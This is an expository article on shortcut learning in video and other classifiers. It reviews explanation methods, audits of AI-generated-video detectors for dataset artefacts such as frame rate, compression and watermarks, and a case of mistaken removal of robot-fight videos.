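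1. It gives Wan-I2V the first frame of the original clip, so every candidate begins at the same moment.
2. It adjusts the noise until the generated video resembles the original, which keeps the search nearby.
3. It runs the generated video through the classifier and adjusts the noise again to lower

   loss = −ln p + λ × (difference in colour statistics)

4. It repeats step 3 with more and more noise-removal steps, from 1 up to 15.

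Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the new label, and λ is 100,000. The colour term compares how colours combine in each frame but not where they are, so people can move while the picture keeps its look. Without this term, the image quality collapsed. The text prompt never includes the new label, so it gives Wan-I2V no information about what a kick looks like.

The researchers applied explanation methods to three classifiers, all versions of the video transformer Video Swin. The first recognises which of four directions a shape is moving in (100% accuracy), the second eight facial emotions (98.9%), and the third 60 actions from the NTU RGB+D dataset (54.2%).

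When Wang and colleagues asked for clips that the third classifier would label "kicking", the results consistently showed someone stepping backward and nobody kicking. They then found that in many of the training clips labeled "kicking", one person kicks and another moves back to dodge. They conclude that the classifier mistakes the retreat for the kick. Someone listing possible shortcuts in advance would probably have thought of the setting and the amount of movement, but not of how the person being kicked moves.

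A much cheaper way to change a label is an adversarial perturbation, which alters the pixels directly in many tiny steps. The researchers compared the two methods on the emotion classifier:

| Measure | Adversarial perturbation | Back to the Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clips whose label changed as intended | 100% | 99% |
| Structural similarity to the original (1 = identical) | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Perceptual distance from the original (0 = identical) | 0.02 | 0.17 |
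| Distance between the sets of videos (FVD, lower is closer) | 0.53 | 275.44 |

The perturbation scores best on every measure but explains nothing, because the change it makes looks like faint noise. The generated clips, by contrast, show a different facial expression. The measures give better scores to small changes, whether or not a person can learn anything from them, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no good measure of an explanation's quality.

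The design also limits which shortcuts the method can find. The first frame is fixed, so the room, the clothes and the camera position can hardly change, and the colour term discourages changes that make a clip redder. The counterfactuals might therefore not show that a violence classifier relies on boxing rings or blood-coloured pixels. The method is also slow, taking about two hours to process one four-second clip on a high-end graphics processor.

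### What heat maps leave out

A heat map marks the parts of each frame that contributed most to the classifier's output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) shows an early example for an HMDB51 clip that a classifier correctly labelled "sit-up". The marked area surrounds the person's upper body, and relevance is highest in the frames where the body moves up or down.

That is less convincing than it looks, because this classifier received only motion vectors, so the map could hardly point to anything except movement. A network that receives ordinary frames could produce the same map while using the movement, the sports clothes or the posture. A map that highlights two people fighting does not show whether a violence classifier used their speed, their clothes or the contact between them. *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020) raises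 this objection to heat maps for 3D convolutional networks and proposes extracting the part of the map that relates to change over time.

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, replace the single map with two masks. An appearance mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, controls blurring:

edited frame = M × original frame + (1 − M) × blurred frame

A motion mask keeps some frames and replaces each of the others with a copy of the nearest kept frame, which stops the movement without removing the objects. The program then searches for small masks that preserve the classifier's answer. The test videos showed kitchens, and the classifiers named a verb and a noun separately, such as "put down" and "plate", so the motion mask could be linked to the verb and the appearance mask to the noun.

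On the EPIC-Kitchens dataset, with the TSM network, the masks kept 10.3% of the pixels and 24.5% of the frames on average. The selected frames evidently matter to the network, because removing them changed its answer in 62% of clips, compared with about 20% for frames selected by two older methods that the researchers had extended with a motion mask.

The masks also pointed to a possible shortcut for the verb "wash" in another kitchen dataset. The motion mask kept an average of only 0.8 of 8 frames, while the classifier remained about 90% confident. The classifier may be responding to a sink full of dishes, whether or not anyone is washing them. Vasu and colleagues call this a candidate static shortcut that should be tested by intervention.

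Using this method on a harm classifier would be harder, because a single "violence" score has no verb and noun to separate. For classifiers with one output, the researchers steer the motion mask towards frames with strong optical flow. This is a problem when testing whether the classifier relies on movement, because the mask favours moving frames from the start. This version also worked less well. On Something-Something V2, TSM's prediction stayed the same in only 13% of clips when only the selected frames were kept. Even two perfect masks would only separate movement from appearance, and would not distinguish speed from contact or clothes from posture.

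### Concepts inside video transformers

Heat maps explain one clip at a time, whereas a shortcut is a habit that shows up across many clips. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, look for recurring patterns in a network's internal features:

1. They divide each video into about a dozen connected regions of space and time, grouping points where the network's features are similar.
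2. They group similar regions from different videos. Each group is a "concept", which a person can inspect by watching the regions in it.
3. They mask a large random selection of concepts at once, measure the loss of accuracy, and repeat this thousands of times. A concept ranks as important if accuracy tends to fall when it is in the selection.

Transformers hardly react when only one concept is masked, so the simpler method of masking concepts one at a time works poorly. For the action "dropping something into something", the most important concept in one network tracked the hand, the object and the container. The second was the container alone, and the third was a fixed region of the picture. The ranking seems informative, because when the researchers removed the lowest-ranked third of the network's attention heads (its parallel processing units), accuracy on six kinds of spilling rose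 from 37.1% to 41.4%.

The method's main weakness for moderation is that it favours compact regions. Kowal and colleagues concede that it works poorly on concepts that are not confined to one place. Camera shake, an overall colour tint and compression traces are all examples of such concepts.

Naming a concept correctly is also difficult. A feature that responds whenever someone runs to the left may encode leftward movement, or it may only encode "person on the right" and then "person on the left". Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, separate the two with 3,000 synthetic videos of a white ball on a grey background. For a video of T frames, let a(t) be the feature's response at the ball's location in frame t, v(t) the ball's speed, and v̄ its average speed. They compute

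C = (1/T) × Σ a(t) × (v(t) − v̄)

The ball's starting positions, some of them outside the picture, are spread so that the ball is equally likely to be at any visible point in every frame. A feature that depends only on position then has the same average response μ in every frame. The average of C over many videos is therefore μ/T × Σ (v(t) − v̄), which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. If the average of C is clearly not zero, the feature must use more than one frame.

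The test found motion features in all three video networks and none in an image network, which cannot have any. It does not show that a feature encodes speed in particular, because acceleration or direction could produce the same result. It also does not show that the network's labels depend on the feature. The researchers found no consistent difference in action recognition between erasing these features and erasing static ones.

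### Describing the decisive parts in words

Another approach isolates the parts of many clips that drive the classifier's decisions, describes them in words, and has a language model look for recurring themes. The closest worked examples are for sound and text, not video.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, planted shortcuts. They trained a classifier on five kinds of sound, but chose the training clips for one kind so that a second sound always accompanied it, such as laughter with applause. They did this for five pairs of sounds. To find the shortcuts, they silenced segments of each clip to see which affected the output, and kept only the most important tenth. Six audio-language models described what remained. A language model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips into a few concepts, and the researchers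 kept those that at least three of the six models supported.

In the table, the score is the average of the accuracy on the target sound and the accuracy on all other sounds.

| Target and planted cue | Score with the cue | Score without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech, car engine |
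| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The first four classifiers' scores fell significantly without the planted shortcuts, so they had learned these shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". It reported no clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut.

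Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but for a classifier without a shortcut, they count a result as correct if the list includes the target sound, even if it also includes other sounds. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the list was "beep", "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers could explain "explosion" as a misheard burst of clapping. Someone who didn't know the right answer would have had three possible shortcuts to investigate.

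A video version would also be limited to finding what a captioning model mentions, as is the text-based dataset audit by Shvetsova and colleagues. It might detect a boxing ring or a red shirt, but probably not a low bitrate or a slight camera shake.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) adds a causal check. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The system keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. If a pattern also seems to influence the classifier, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and the system measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

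They tested this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Of 625 proposed patterns, 10 passed the statistical filter. The rewriting test confirmed nine of these for the language network BERT and six for the similar network RoBERTa. Removing shared words from the two sentences, for example, lowered the probability of "follows" by an average of 15 points. None of these shortcuts had been planted, but several match biases that researchers had already described, and the language model's training data may have included those descriptions.

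The pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but it failed the test for both networks. It is a weak example of a shortcut that the data permits but the models do not use, which is how Ravuru and Srivastava present it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two patterns that the test confirmed for BERT. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a significant result.

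The results for toxic comments are more relevant to moderation. The test confirmed all ten patterns that passed the filter. Removing names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 52 percentage points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. These figures may overstate the effect of each pattern, because the rewriting removed patterns together when they occurred together. The paper lists both group names and insults as spurious, but an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic, while the name of a religion is not. The rewriting test cannot show which patterns are spurious, because that depends on the moderation rule.

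### Testing the backward step

Wang and colleagues traced the backward step to the training clips but did not confirm this with an edit, and the step might not be the change that mattered. In another of their examples, a version of the method without step 2 turned a salute into a cheer by making the actor step right and then raise both arms. The full method produced a cheer without the sideways step, and the classifier was 98% confident in both. A counterfactual can therefore contain a conspicuous movement that the classifier doesn't need.

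Someone stepping backward may also lean back and raise their arms. Wan-I2V could have learned to combine these movements, because the researchers had adapted it to the same NTU RGB+D training clips. Four kinds of clip would separate the possible cues. The table shows the "kicking" score to expect if the classifier relied on only one of them:

| Clip | Relies on the kick | Relies on the backward step | Relies on the defensive posture |
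|---|---|---|---|
| One person kicks, the other leans back and steps away | High | High | High |
| One person kicks, the other stands upright and still | High | Low | Low |
| Nobody kicks, one person steps back upright | Low | High | Low |
| Nobody kicks, one person leans back with raised arms, feet still | Low | Low | High |

Computer-rendered people, as in Ctrl-A-Bias, would allow the step to change while the kick stays identical. A simpler test is to reverse real footage of someone stepping forward, so that they appear to step backward with the same clothes, room and motion energy. If reversal raises the "kicking" score, the direction of movement matters. Reversed hugs could again serve as the control for backward playback.

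If the backward step is confirmed as a shortcut, a violence classifier that also relied on it would tend to flag people stepping back from a kerb and miss kicks aimed at someone lying on the ground.

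## Audits of classifiers that detect AI-generated video

Low bitrate and compression traces are among the most likely shortcuts for a detector of AI-generated video, but explanation methods can easily miss them. Auditors can look for them more directly by measuring how the files of real and generated clips differ and then processing all the files the same way.

### How the benchmarks are put together

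Researchers who build a benchmark usually take the real clips from one or two existing collections and the generated clips from several video generators. All the real clips then share a history of selection, cutting and compression, while each generator has its own usual length, frame rate and picture size. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, measured these differences in four public benchmarks:

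| Benchmark | Source of the real clips | Frames per second, real / generated | Median number of frames, real / generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenVidBench | Vript and HD-VG-130M | 30 / 10 | 250 / 16 |
| AIGVDBench | OpenVid-HD | 30 / 24 | 158 / 33 |
| GenVideo | MSR-VTT, plus Kinetics-400 added for the audit | 3 to 30 / 8 | 89 / 29 |
| DVF | YouTube | 30 / 8 | 484 / 36 |

A typical real clip in GenVidBench lasts about eight seconds, and a typical generated one lasts less than two. AIGVDBench has the most similar frame rates between real and generated clips, but its real clips are mostly 1920×1080 pixels, while clips from each of its seven generators are usually 960×544 or smaller. A detector could therefore score well on these benchmarks by recognising where a clip came from. Cakiroglu and colleagues use the term "corpus identity" for a score's dependence on the source collection.

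Detectors in related fields have also learned shortcuts. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors of AI-generated images had learned differences in JPEG compression and image size from a widely used dataset. *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (Smeu, Boldișor and colleagues, 2025) found that the fake videos in datasets of deepfakes with sound tended to begin with a moment of silence. Detectors trained on those datasets did not generalise once the silence was gone.

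### Less movement and repeated frames

AI-generated clips often contain less motion than real ones. In *Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection*, Michels, Jorissen and Michiels (2026) tested four motion-based detectors and found them highly sensitive to this difference. All four did little better than chance on a dataset without the difference. Their performance also dropped severely when the researchers rebalanced the datasets or made simple changes to the picture. An existing detector that analyses fine image detail by frequency did well on every dataset.

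Cakiroglu and colleagues report that in the same study, three of the four detectors fall to chance on a rebalanced set. Michels and colleagues write in their abstract that all four do so on a dataset that lacks the movement difference, and they mention rebalancing separately. The two counts may therefore refer to different tests. The rebalanced test is the better evidence about movement, because a separate dataset may also contain videos from generators that are harder to detect.

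The difference in movement does not appear in every dataset. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that the average amount of movement, measured over the same number of frames per clip, separated real from generated clips with an AUC of only 0.48 on GenVidBench and 0.49 on AIGVDBench. On GenVidBench, unequal frame rates may hide a difference in speed, because successive frames of a generated clip are about three times as far apart in time as those of a real clip. Frame rates cannot explain the result on AIGVDBench, where the researchers had converted every clip to the same rate.

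Michels and colleagues also found faults in how the detectors select frames. The clearest example is ReStraV, which Internò, Geirhos and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening*. It takes 24 frames from a two-second stretch of the clip, and an image network converts each frame into a list of numbers z(t). ReStraV then measures how far the list moves from one frame to the next, and how sharply its path turns:

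Δ(t) = z(t+1) − z(t)

step length = |Δ(t)|

cosine of the turning angle = Δ(t) · Δ(t+1) / ( |Δ(t)| × |Δ(t+1)| )

Selecting 24 frames from two seconds of video without repeats requires at least 12 frames per second. A real clip at 30 frames per second has 60 frames to choose from. A generated clip at 8 frames per second has only 16, so at least eight of the selected frames are repeats, and each repeat produces a step of length zero. Clips shorter than two seconds also cause repeats. According to Cakiroglu and colleagues, Michels's team showed that a single feature that detects repeated frames nearly matches ReStraV's accuracy. Detecting repeated frames is therefore a single-cue baseline on these benchmarks that requires no information about what the video shows.

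### What the file reveals before anyone decodes it

Cakiroglu and colleagues built three linear classifiers, which they call probes, to find out how much each kind of information reveals.

The container probe uses only frame types. The common video format H.264 stores some frames whole (I-frames), some as changes from an earlier frame (P-frames), and some as changes from both an earlier and a later frame (B-frames). The file lists each frame's type, so software can count them without reconstructing any frames. The codec-motion probe uses 13 statistics of the motion vectors in the file, such as their average length and how regularly the movement varies. The appearance probe averages CLIP's descriptions of the frames in a clip and reduces the result to 13 numbers.

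The researchers held out one generator at a time, trained each probe on the others, and tested it on the one held out. On GenVidBench, a probe using only the three frame-type counts reached an AUC of 0.999. Real clips in that dataset have hundreds of P- and B-frames, while generated clips have a few dozen at most.

To remove such differences, the researchers put every clip through the same procedure:

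1. Convert it to 8 frames per second and 512×512 pixels.
2. Compress it with the same H.264 software at the same quality setting, with an I-frame at least every 12 frames.
3. Discard the clip if it has fewer than 12 P- and B-frames with movement.
4. For the remaining clips, use only the part up to the twelfth such frame.

Steps 3 and 4 form the length filter. The table shows the container probe's AUC with and without these measures.

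| Benchmark | As published | Length filter only | Re-encoding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenVidBench | 0.999 | 0.578 | 0.975 | 0.481 |
| AIGVDBench | 0.997 | 0.945 | 0.929 | 0.633 |
| GenVideo with Kinetics-400 | 0.839 | 0.704 | 0.952 | 0.613 |
| DVF | 0.893 | 0.785 | 0.800 | 0.625 |

Neither the length filter nor re-encoding is enough by itself. On AIGVDBench, the length filter gives every clip 12 P- and B-frames in total, but real clips average 8.7 P-frames and 3.3 B-frames, while generated clips have roughly the reverse. On GenVideo, re-encoding alone makes the leak worse, probably because MSR-VTT's clips come at only 3 frames per second and so have few frames for their length until re-encoding adds more.

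Even after both measures, the probe's AUC is 0.61 to 0.63 on three benchmarks, although the 95% interval for AIGVDBench (0.48 to 0.79) includes chance. Some leakage remains because the compression software assigns frame types based on what is in the picture. Imposing a fixed pattern of frame types and keeping only clips of at least two seconds gives every clip the same counts, which reduces the AUC to exactly 0.5. It also removes a third of the remaining AIGVDBench clips, including every clip from two generators.

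The container probe shows which shortcuts a benchmark permits, but most detectors never receive the frame types. Length and frame rate can still affect a detector by changing which frames it selects, as in ReStraV. When the researchers re-encoded every GenVidBench clip, ReStraV's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.60 on the same clips. At 8 frames per second, real clips also have repeated frames, so repeats no longer indicate the label.

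The drop might overstate how much ReStraV depended on repeats, because repeated frames could also hide differences between real and generated motion. Selecting 16 frames instead of 24 would avoid repeats in most clips without adding any to the real ones. On AIGVDBench, however, the same re-encoding raised ReStraV's AUC from 0.67 to 0.78, so it does not always remove the signal ReStraV measures.

### The identity floor

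Re-encoding cannot remove every difference between collections. One may contain mostly cooking shows and another mostly sport, or one may have been recorded on an older camera or compressed more heavily. To measure how much of this difference remains, Cakiroglu and colleagues train the same kind of classifier, with the same features, to tell two collections of real video apart. This classifier's AUC, called the identity floor, reflects only differences in origin, because neither collection contains generated video.

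The next table compares this floor with the detection scores. *Seeing What Matters* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) presented WaveRep, a detector that looks for traces generators leave in the pixels. WaveRep appears twice because the auditors tested both its final scores and its internal features. FVMD describes motion by tracking points, and RAFT estimates optical flow.

| Features | GenVidBench, real or generated | Identity floor | AIGVDBench, real or generated |
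|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep, final scores | 0.996 | 0.534 | 0.981 |
| WaveRep, internal features | 0.999 | 0.777 | 0.999 |
| ReStraV | 0.931 | 0.586 | 0.673 |
| FVMD | 0.880 | 0.574 | 0.606 |
| RAFT | 0.855 | 0.627 | 0.648 |
| CLIP (appearance probe) | 0.852 | 0.766 | 0.750 |
| Motion vectors (codec-motion probe) | 0.832 | 0.643 | 0.602 |
| D3 | 0.557 | 0.546 | 0.722 |

These figures are for clips before the common re-encoding, except for the codec-motion probe. The last column is for classifiers retrained on AIGVDBench. ReStraV's 0.931 covers seven generators, but its 0.85 before re-encoding covers only the five whose clips pass the length filter.

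CLIP and RAFT have nearly the same detection score on GenVidBench, but CLIP separates the two real collections much better. That makes its detection score more suspect, though it does not prove that the classifier used origin. Detecting generated video and separating the real collections are different tasks, so subtracting one AUC from the other does not give a "true" detection score. The researchers treat a difference below 0.15 only as a warning sign. After re-encoding, ReStraV's score of 0.60 is almost equal to its floor of 0.59.

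ReStraV's results also show that the floor can miss a shortcut. Before re-encoding, ReStraV scored 0.345 above its floor, one of the largest differences in the table, even though repeated frames were raising its score. Both real collections in GenVidBench come from YouTube at 30 frames per second, so neither has repeated frames, and comparing them cannot reveal that cue.

The floor also did not predict which scores would hold up on another benchmark. Of the six feature sets that exceeded their floor by at least 0.15, only the two from WaveRep kept their scores on AIGVDBench. WaveRep may have done well there partly because its published version was trained on videos from two of the five AIGVDBench generators in the test.

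D3's low score is harder to interpret. Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025), in *D3*, base their detector on how the change between frames itself changes:

Δ²f(t) = f(t+1) − 2f(t) + f(t−1)

where f(t) is a network's description of frame t. The auditors averaged D3's features over time before training their classifier. If they averaged these differences with their signs, almost everything cancels, because the sum over a clip of N frames is

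[f(N) − f(N−1)] − [f(2) − f(1)]

Only the first and last steps are left. The 0.557 would then be weak evidence about the published detector, though Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles with completely static videos.

Few benchmarks can be used to measure a real-against-real floor, meaning how well two collections of real video can be told apart. Of the four, only GenVidBench provides two real collections with a source label for each clip. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried to create another test by adding Kinetics-400 to GenVideo, but the codec-motion probe separated the two real collections with an AUC of 0.976 and real from generated clips with an AUC of only 0.806. They declined to rank detectors on that set. Of the 20 papers they surveyed on detecting or evaluating AI-generated video, two re-encoded every clip the same way, one fully checked the files with a simple probe, and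 none fully measured a real-against-real floor.

### Real videos flagged as generated

On a platform, a classifier that relies on corpus identity can wrongly flag real videos as AI-generated. Cakiroglu and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that the classifier flagged 5% of the real clips in its own benchmark, then ran it on real clips from six collections. The table shows some of the resulting false-positive rates.

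| Features and training benchmark | Vript | AIGVDBench | MSR-VTT | Kinetics-400 | DVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion vectors, AIGVDBench | 28% | 5% | 26% | 31% | 30% |
| CLIP, GenVidBench | 4% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| ReStraV, GenVidBench | 4% | 5% | 28% | 3% | 5% |
| ReStraV, AIGVDBench | 9% | 5% | 90% | 10% | 12% |
| WaveRep final scores, GenVidBench | 5% | 7% | 7% | 3% | 27% |
| WaveRep internal features, AIGVDBench | 10% | 5% | 100% | 60% | 48% |

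Classifiers using motion vectors, CLIP, ReStraV and WaveRep each flagged at least 15% of the clips in at least one other collection of real videos as AI-generated. WaveRep's internal features gave an almost perfect AUC on both benchmarks, but a classifier using them flagged every real clip from MSR-VTT.

MSR-VTT is an extreme case. The original videos run at 25 to 30 frames per second, but GenVideo distributes them at 3 frames per second and in a small format, so they resemble generated clips in both respects. The high error rates could mean that a classifier had learned what the real videos in its training set look like or how benchmark makers process generated clips, both of which are shortcuts.

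To separate the effects of processing from those of content, the researchers changed one property of the same real clips at a time and scored them again. These controlled edits resemble the background swaps used for action recognition, but leave the events untouched. ReStraV trained on AIGVDBench flagged 5% of that benchmark's own real clips after ordinary re-encoding, but 72% after conversion to 8 frames per second. Based on its final scores, WaveRep flagged 24% to 27% of DVF's real clips, which use the older MPEG-4 format, but at most 6% of them after conversion to H.264. A genuine video from an old camera could therefore be flagged because of its file format.

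Re-encoding all the training and test clips the same way helped only some of the classifiers. WaveRep's final scores then gave at most 9% false positives on any collection, and CLIP's at most 13%, but ReStraV trained on AIGVDBench still flagged 43% of MSR-VTT. Converting a clip from 3 to 8 frames per second fills it with repeated frames, so the re-encoded MSR-VTT clips still differed from those in the other collections.

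ReStraV's failure on AIGVDBench came from unfamiliar generated video, not from corpus identity. After training on GenVidBench, it flagged only 5% of AIGVDBench's real clips, but it caught 22% of the generated ones, compared with 92% on GenVidBench. An overall AUC would not have shown whether the errors were on real or generated clips.

### What recalibration costs

An operator can reduce false alarms by recalibrating the detector, which doesn't require retraining. The operator scores a sample of real videos of the kind the detector will be used on, then sets a new threshold so that 5% of them score above it.

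Cakiroglu and colleagues used half of the real clips in a new benchmark to choose the threshold and the other half to check it. The average false-positive rate returned to between 4.1% and 6.8% for every classifier and pair of benchmarks. That much follows from the method, since both halves come from the same source. The informative result is how many generated clips the classifier still catches:

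| Features | False positives, old threshold | Generated clips caught, old threshold | Generated clips caught, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion vectors | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| ReStraV | 9% | 39% | 22% |
| CLIP | 9% | 40% | 35% |
| WaveRep, final scores | 5% | 95% | 93% |
| WaveRep, internal features | 8% | 99% | 99% |

Raising the threshold to remove false flags also removes many correct ones when the scores of real and generated clips overlap, but few when nearly all generated clips score far above the real ones.

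If 1% of 100,000 uploads are AI-generated, the ReStraV classifier with its old threshold catches 390 of the 1,000 generated clips and wrongly flags about 8,900 real ones. With a new threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it catches 220 and wrongly flags about 4,950. The new threshold wrongly flags about 4,000 fewer real uploads, but only about 4% of flagged clips are AI-generated at either threshold.

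Recalibration also requires a sample of videos known to be real and representative of a platform's uploads. These uploads include phone footage, screen recordings, old films and files that other sites have already compressed. A single threshold could give a 5% false positive rate overall but a far higher rate for one of these groups, so an operator would need to check each group separately.

### Picture quality and watermarks

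A detector can also learn that good picture quality means "generated". Fang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Real Data Lies* that the real videos in training sets are typically of lower quality than the generated ones. Detectors that learn this difference do well when the real test videos resemble those used in training, even if the test includes new generators, but fail on professional or ultra-high-definition footage. The researchers propose matching the quality of real and generated training clips, then covering the full range of quality from blurred to sharp. They report that this improved generalisation for several types of network.

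The direction of this shortcut depends on the dataset. In AIGVDBench, the real clips usually have larger frames than the generated ones. In the audit by Cakiroglu's team, several classifiers too often flagged the small, low-frame-rate clips of MSR-VTT as AI-generated. Adding high-definition real footage to a test set would reveal the error that Fang and colleagues describe, but not the opposite error.

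In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) tested whether detectors rely on the visible watermarks that companies deliberately put on generated videos. They collected 3,000 real videos without watermarks and 3,500 videos generated by Sora, Sora 2, Pika, Open-Sora 2 and KLing. They evaluated ten models, then edited the test clips. They removed the watermark from generated clips and filled the gap with plausible background, and they pasted a copy of Sora 2's watermark onto real clips.

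| Model | Generated clips caught, with watermark / removed | Real clips accepted, unmarked / fake watermark |
|---|---|---|
| DuB3D-FF | 78.4% / 69.3% | 86.4% / 77.8% |
| VideoSwin-T | 65.3% / 59.1% | 81.5% / 72.4% |
| D3 | 69.5% / 63.0% | 74.9% / 67.5% |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 71.2% / 61.8% | 60.2% / 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26.1% / 22.4% | 83.4% / 85.0% |

Removing watermarks made all ten models catch a smaller share of generated clips, with drops of 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Adding a fake watermark made nine models flag more real clips, and the tenth, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, showed no significant change. The paper's results list has eight changes significant at the 1% level in each test, but the number in its abstract is seven.

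Filling in part of the picture to remove a watermark could itself affect a detector, so the researchers also used the same software on an unmarked patch of equal size. This changed accuracy by at most two points. Removing Sora 2's watermark, which is overlaid on the picture, lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points, compared with 3 to 6 for Pika and Open-Sora 2. Training that accounted for watermarks recovered 3 to 4 points in both tests.

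Wang, Liu and Sun conclude that detectors actively rely on watermarks. This is plausible for most of the models, but DuB3D-FF still caught 69.3% of the generated clips without watermarks, so they cannot be its main cue. The explanation also fits D3 poorly, because D3 needs no training and so should not have learned to associate watermarks with generated video, yet it lost about as much as the trained detectors. A watermark may change D3's measurements directly, for example by adding a static area to the picture.

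Pasting an ordinary television logo onto real clips would be a useful further control. If the logo caused as many false alarms as Sora 2's mark, the detectors would be responding to any overlay. A genuine watermark is a legitimate cue, but it becomes a shortcut when a detector labels a generated clip as real because someone has cropped out the mark, or flags a real clip because someone has added one.

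### Datasets with a standard format

Some researchers try to remove the shortcuts before training. In *VidGuard-R1*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that real videos in GenVideo often last more than 10 seconds, while generated ones typically last less than 4. Their detector, a vision-language model that explains its answers, reached over 96% accuracy on GenVideo and GenVidBench, and they attribute this to differences such as video length.

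One dataset contains 70,000 real and 70,000 generated videos with the same bitrate, resolution and frame rate, so that classifiers can't use differences in these properties to tell them apart. To match the content too, the generated videos were made by giving a video generator the first frame of each real clip and a description of what happens in it. The best accuracy on this dataset was just over 86%.

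The lower figure fits their explanation, but it does not prove that shortcuts caused the ten-point drop. Generated clips that start from a real photograph may be harder to recognise, and the generators, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX, are more advanced than many in the older benchmarks. Park and colleagues also report that their model scores over 95% on existing benchmarks without training on them. A model can learn a benchmark's length difference only by training on that benchmark or on one with a similar difference, so a model may not need such differences to score highly.

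The paper overstates its case by calling the new dataset shortcut-free. It does not standardise the amount of movement, the real clips come from only two collections, and equal bitrates do not guarantee equal frame types. Running the container probe on the dataset would be an easy check.

One of the training methods could itself add a shortcut. It repeats or reverses part of a clip and rewards the model for calling the result fake, even when the original is real. This is meant to teach the model to notice unnatural changes over time. But people post real videos that loop or run backwards, and a detector trained this way might flag them as fake.

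### Why some differences have to stay

Researchers can equalise frame types and clip length between real and generated videos without altering the evidence a detector needs, because neither is a trace of generation. Equalising compression can alter that evidence, because many detectors look for faint patterns that generators leave in fine detail, and compression changes the same detail.

Compression software divides a picture into small blocks and describes each as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength c of each pattern to a multiple of some step q:

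stored strength = q × round(c / q)

A fine pattern of strength 4 survives as 3 when q = 3 but becomes zero when q = 10. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) points out that the traces used by frequency-based detectors lie in the range that platforms' software rounds most coarsely. Compressing all clips heavily enough to erase the differences between collections could therefore also erase the generator's traces. If no measurable difference remained between real and generated clips, every detector would have an AUC of 0.5, even one that had relied only on genuine traces.

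The re-encoding in the audit by Cakiroglu and colleagues was milder than that. It lowered the AUC of WaveRep's final scores on GenVidBench from 0.995 to 0.971. This small drop may have occurred because compression removed a shortcut or because it damaged a genuine trace, and the researchers acknowledge that a lower score after re-encoding is ambiguous in this way.

Another experiment was meant to remove information about a clip's origin from the features instead of the files. The combinations of measurements that best separated the real clips of two benchmarks were deleted, and the classifiers were retrained. Their average AUC on the new benchmark was 0.797, compared with 0.801 without any adjustment. Deleting the combinations that separated GenVidBench's two real collections made those collections nearly indistinguishable to CLIP, whose AUC for that task fell from 0.85 to 0.55. But CLIP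 could still distinguish them from AIGVDBench's real clips with an AUC of 0.92, down from 0.93. The measurements that reveal a clip's origin evidently differ from one pair of collections to the next, so deleting them for one pair does not hide origin in others.

Another option is to make the generated examples from the real ones. Some image datasets pair each real picture with a copy that a generator's network has compressed and reconstructed. The two have the same content, so if they are saved in the same format, they differ mainly in the traces left by reconstruction. A detector trained on such pairs has little opportunity to learn where the original came from, though it may miss generators whose reconstruction step leaves different traces.

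## Harm classifiers in use and on AI-generated video

Auditors can run an AI-generated-video detector on clips they choose. Outsiders can seldom test large platforms' harm classifiers this way. They can see which videos disappear and read the totals companies publish, but companies rarely release the classifiers' scores.

### Robot fights and cockfights

In August 2019, YouTube removed videos of robot combat, a sport in which remote-controlled machines try to disable each other. The notices cited a rule against making animals suffer or forcing them to fight. YouTube said the removals were probably mistakes. Cuthbertson (2019), in *YouTube removes videos of robots fighting for 'animal cruelty'*, reported that hundreds of videos were removed. Gizmodo's *YouTube Concedes Robot Fight Videos Are Not Actually Animal Cruelty* mentions only "several" videos, along with one builder's estimate that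 10 to 15 builders had lost some.

A shortcut is an obvious explanation, because a robot match and a cockfight both show two small opponents charging at each other in an enclosure. Creators blamed a new algorithm meant to detect animal abuse, but Gizmodo reported that it was unclear whether an algorithm or a person had made the decisions. The text around the videos is another possible cause, since some of the robots had animal names. Those names can't explain every removal, because one removed video showed a match between Speed Wedge and Ubersaw, neither of which is named after an animal. Uploading the same match under several titles would have helped separate the two explanations.

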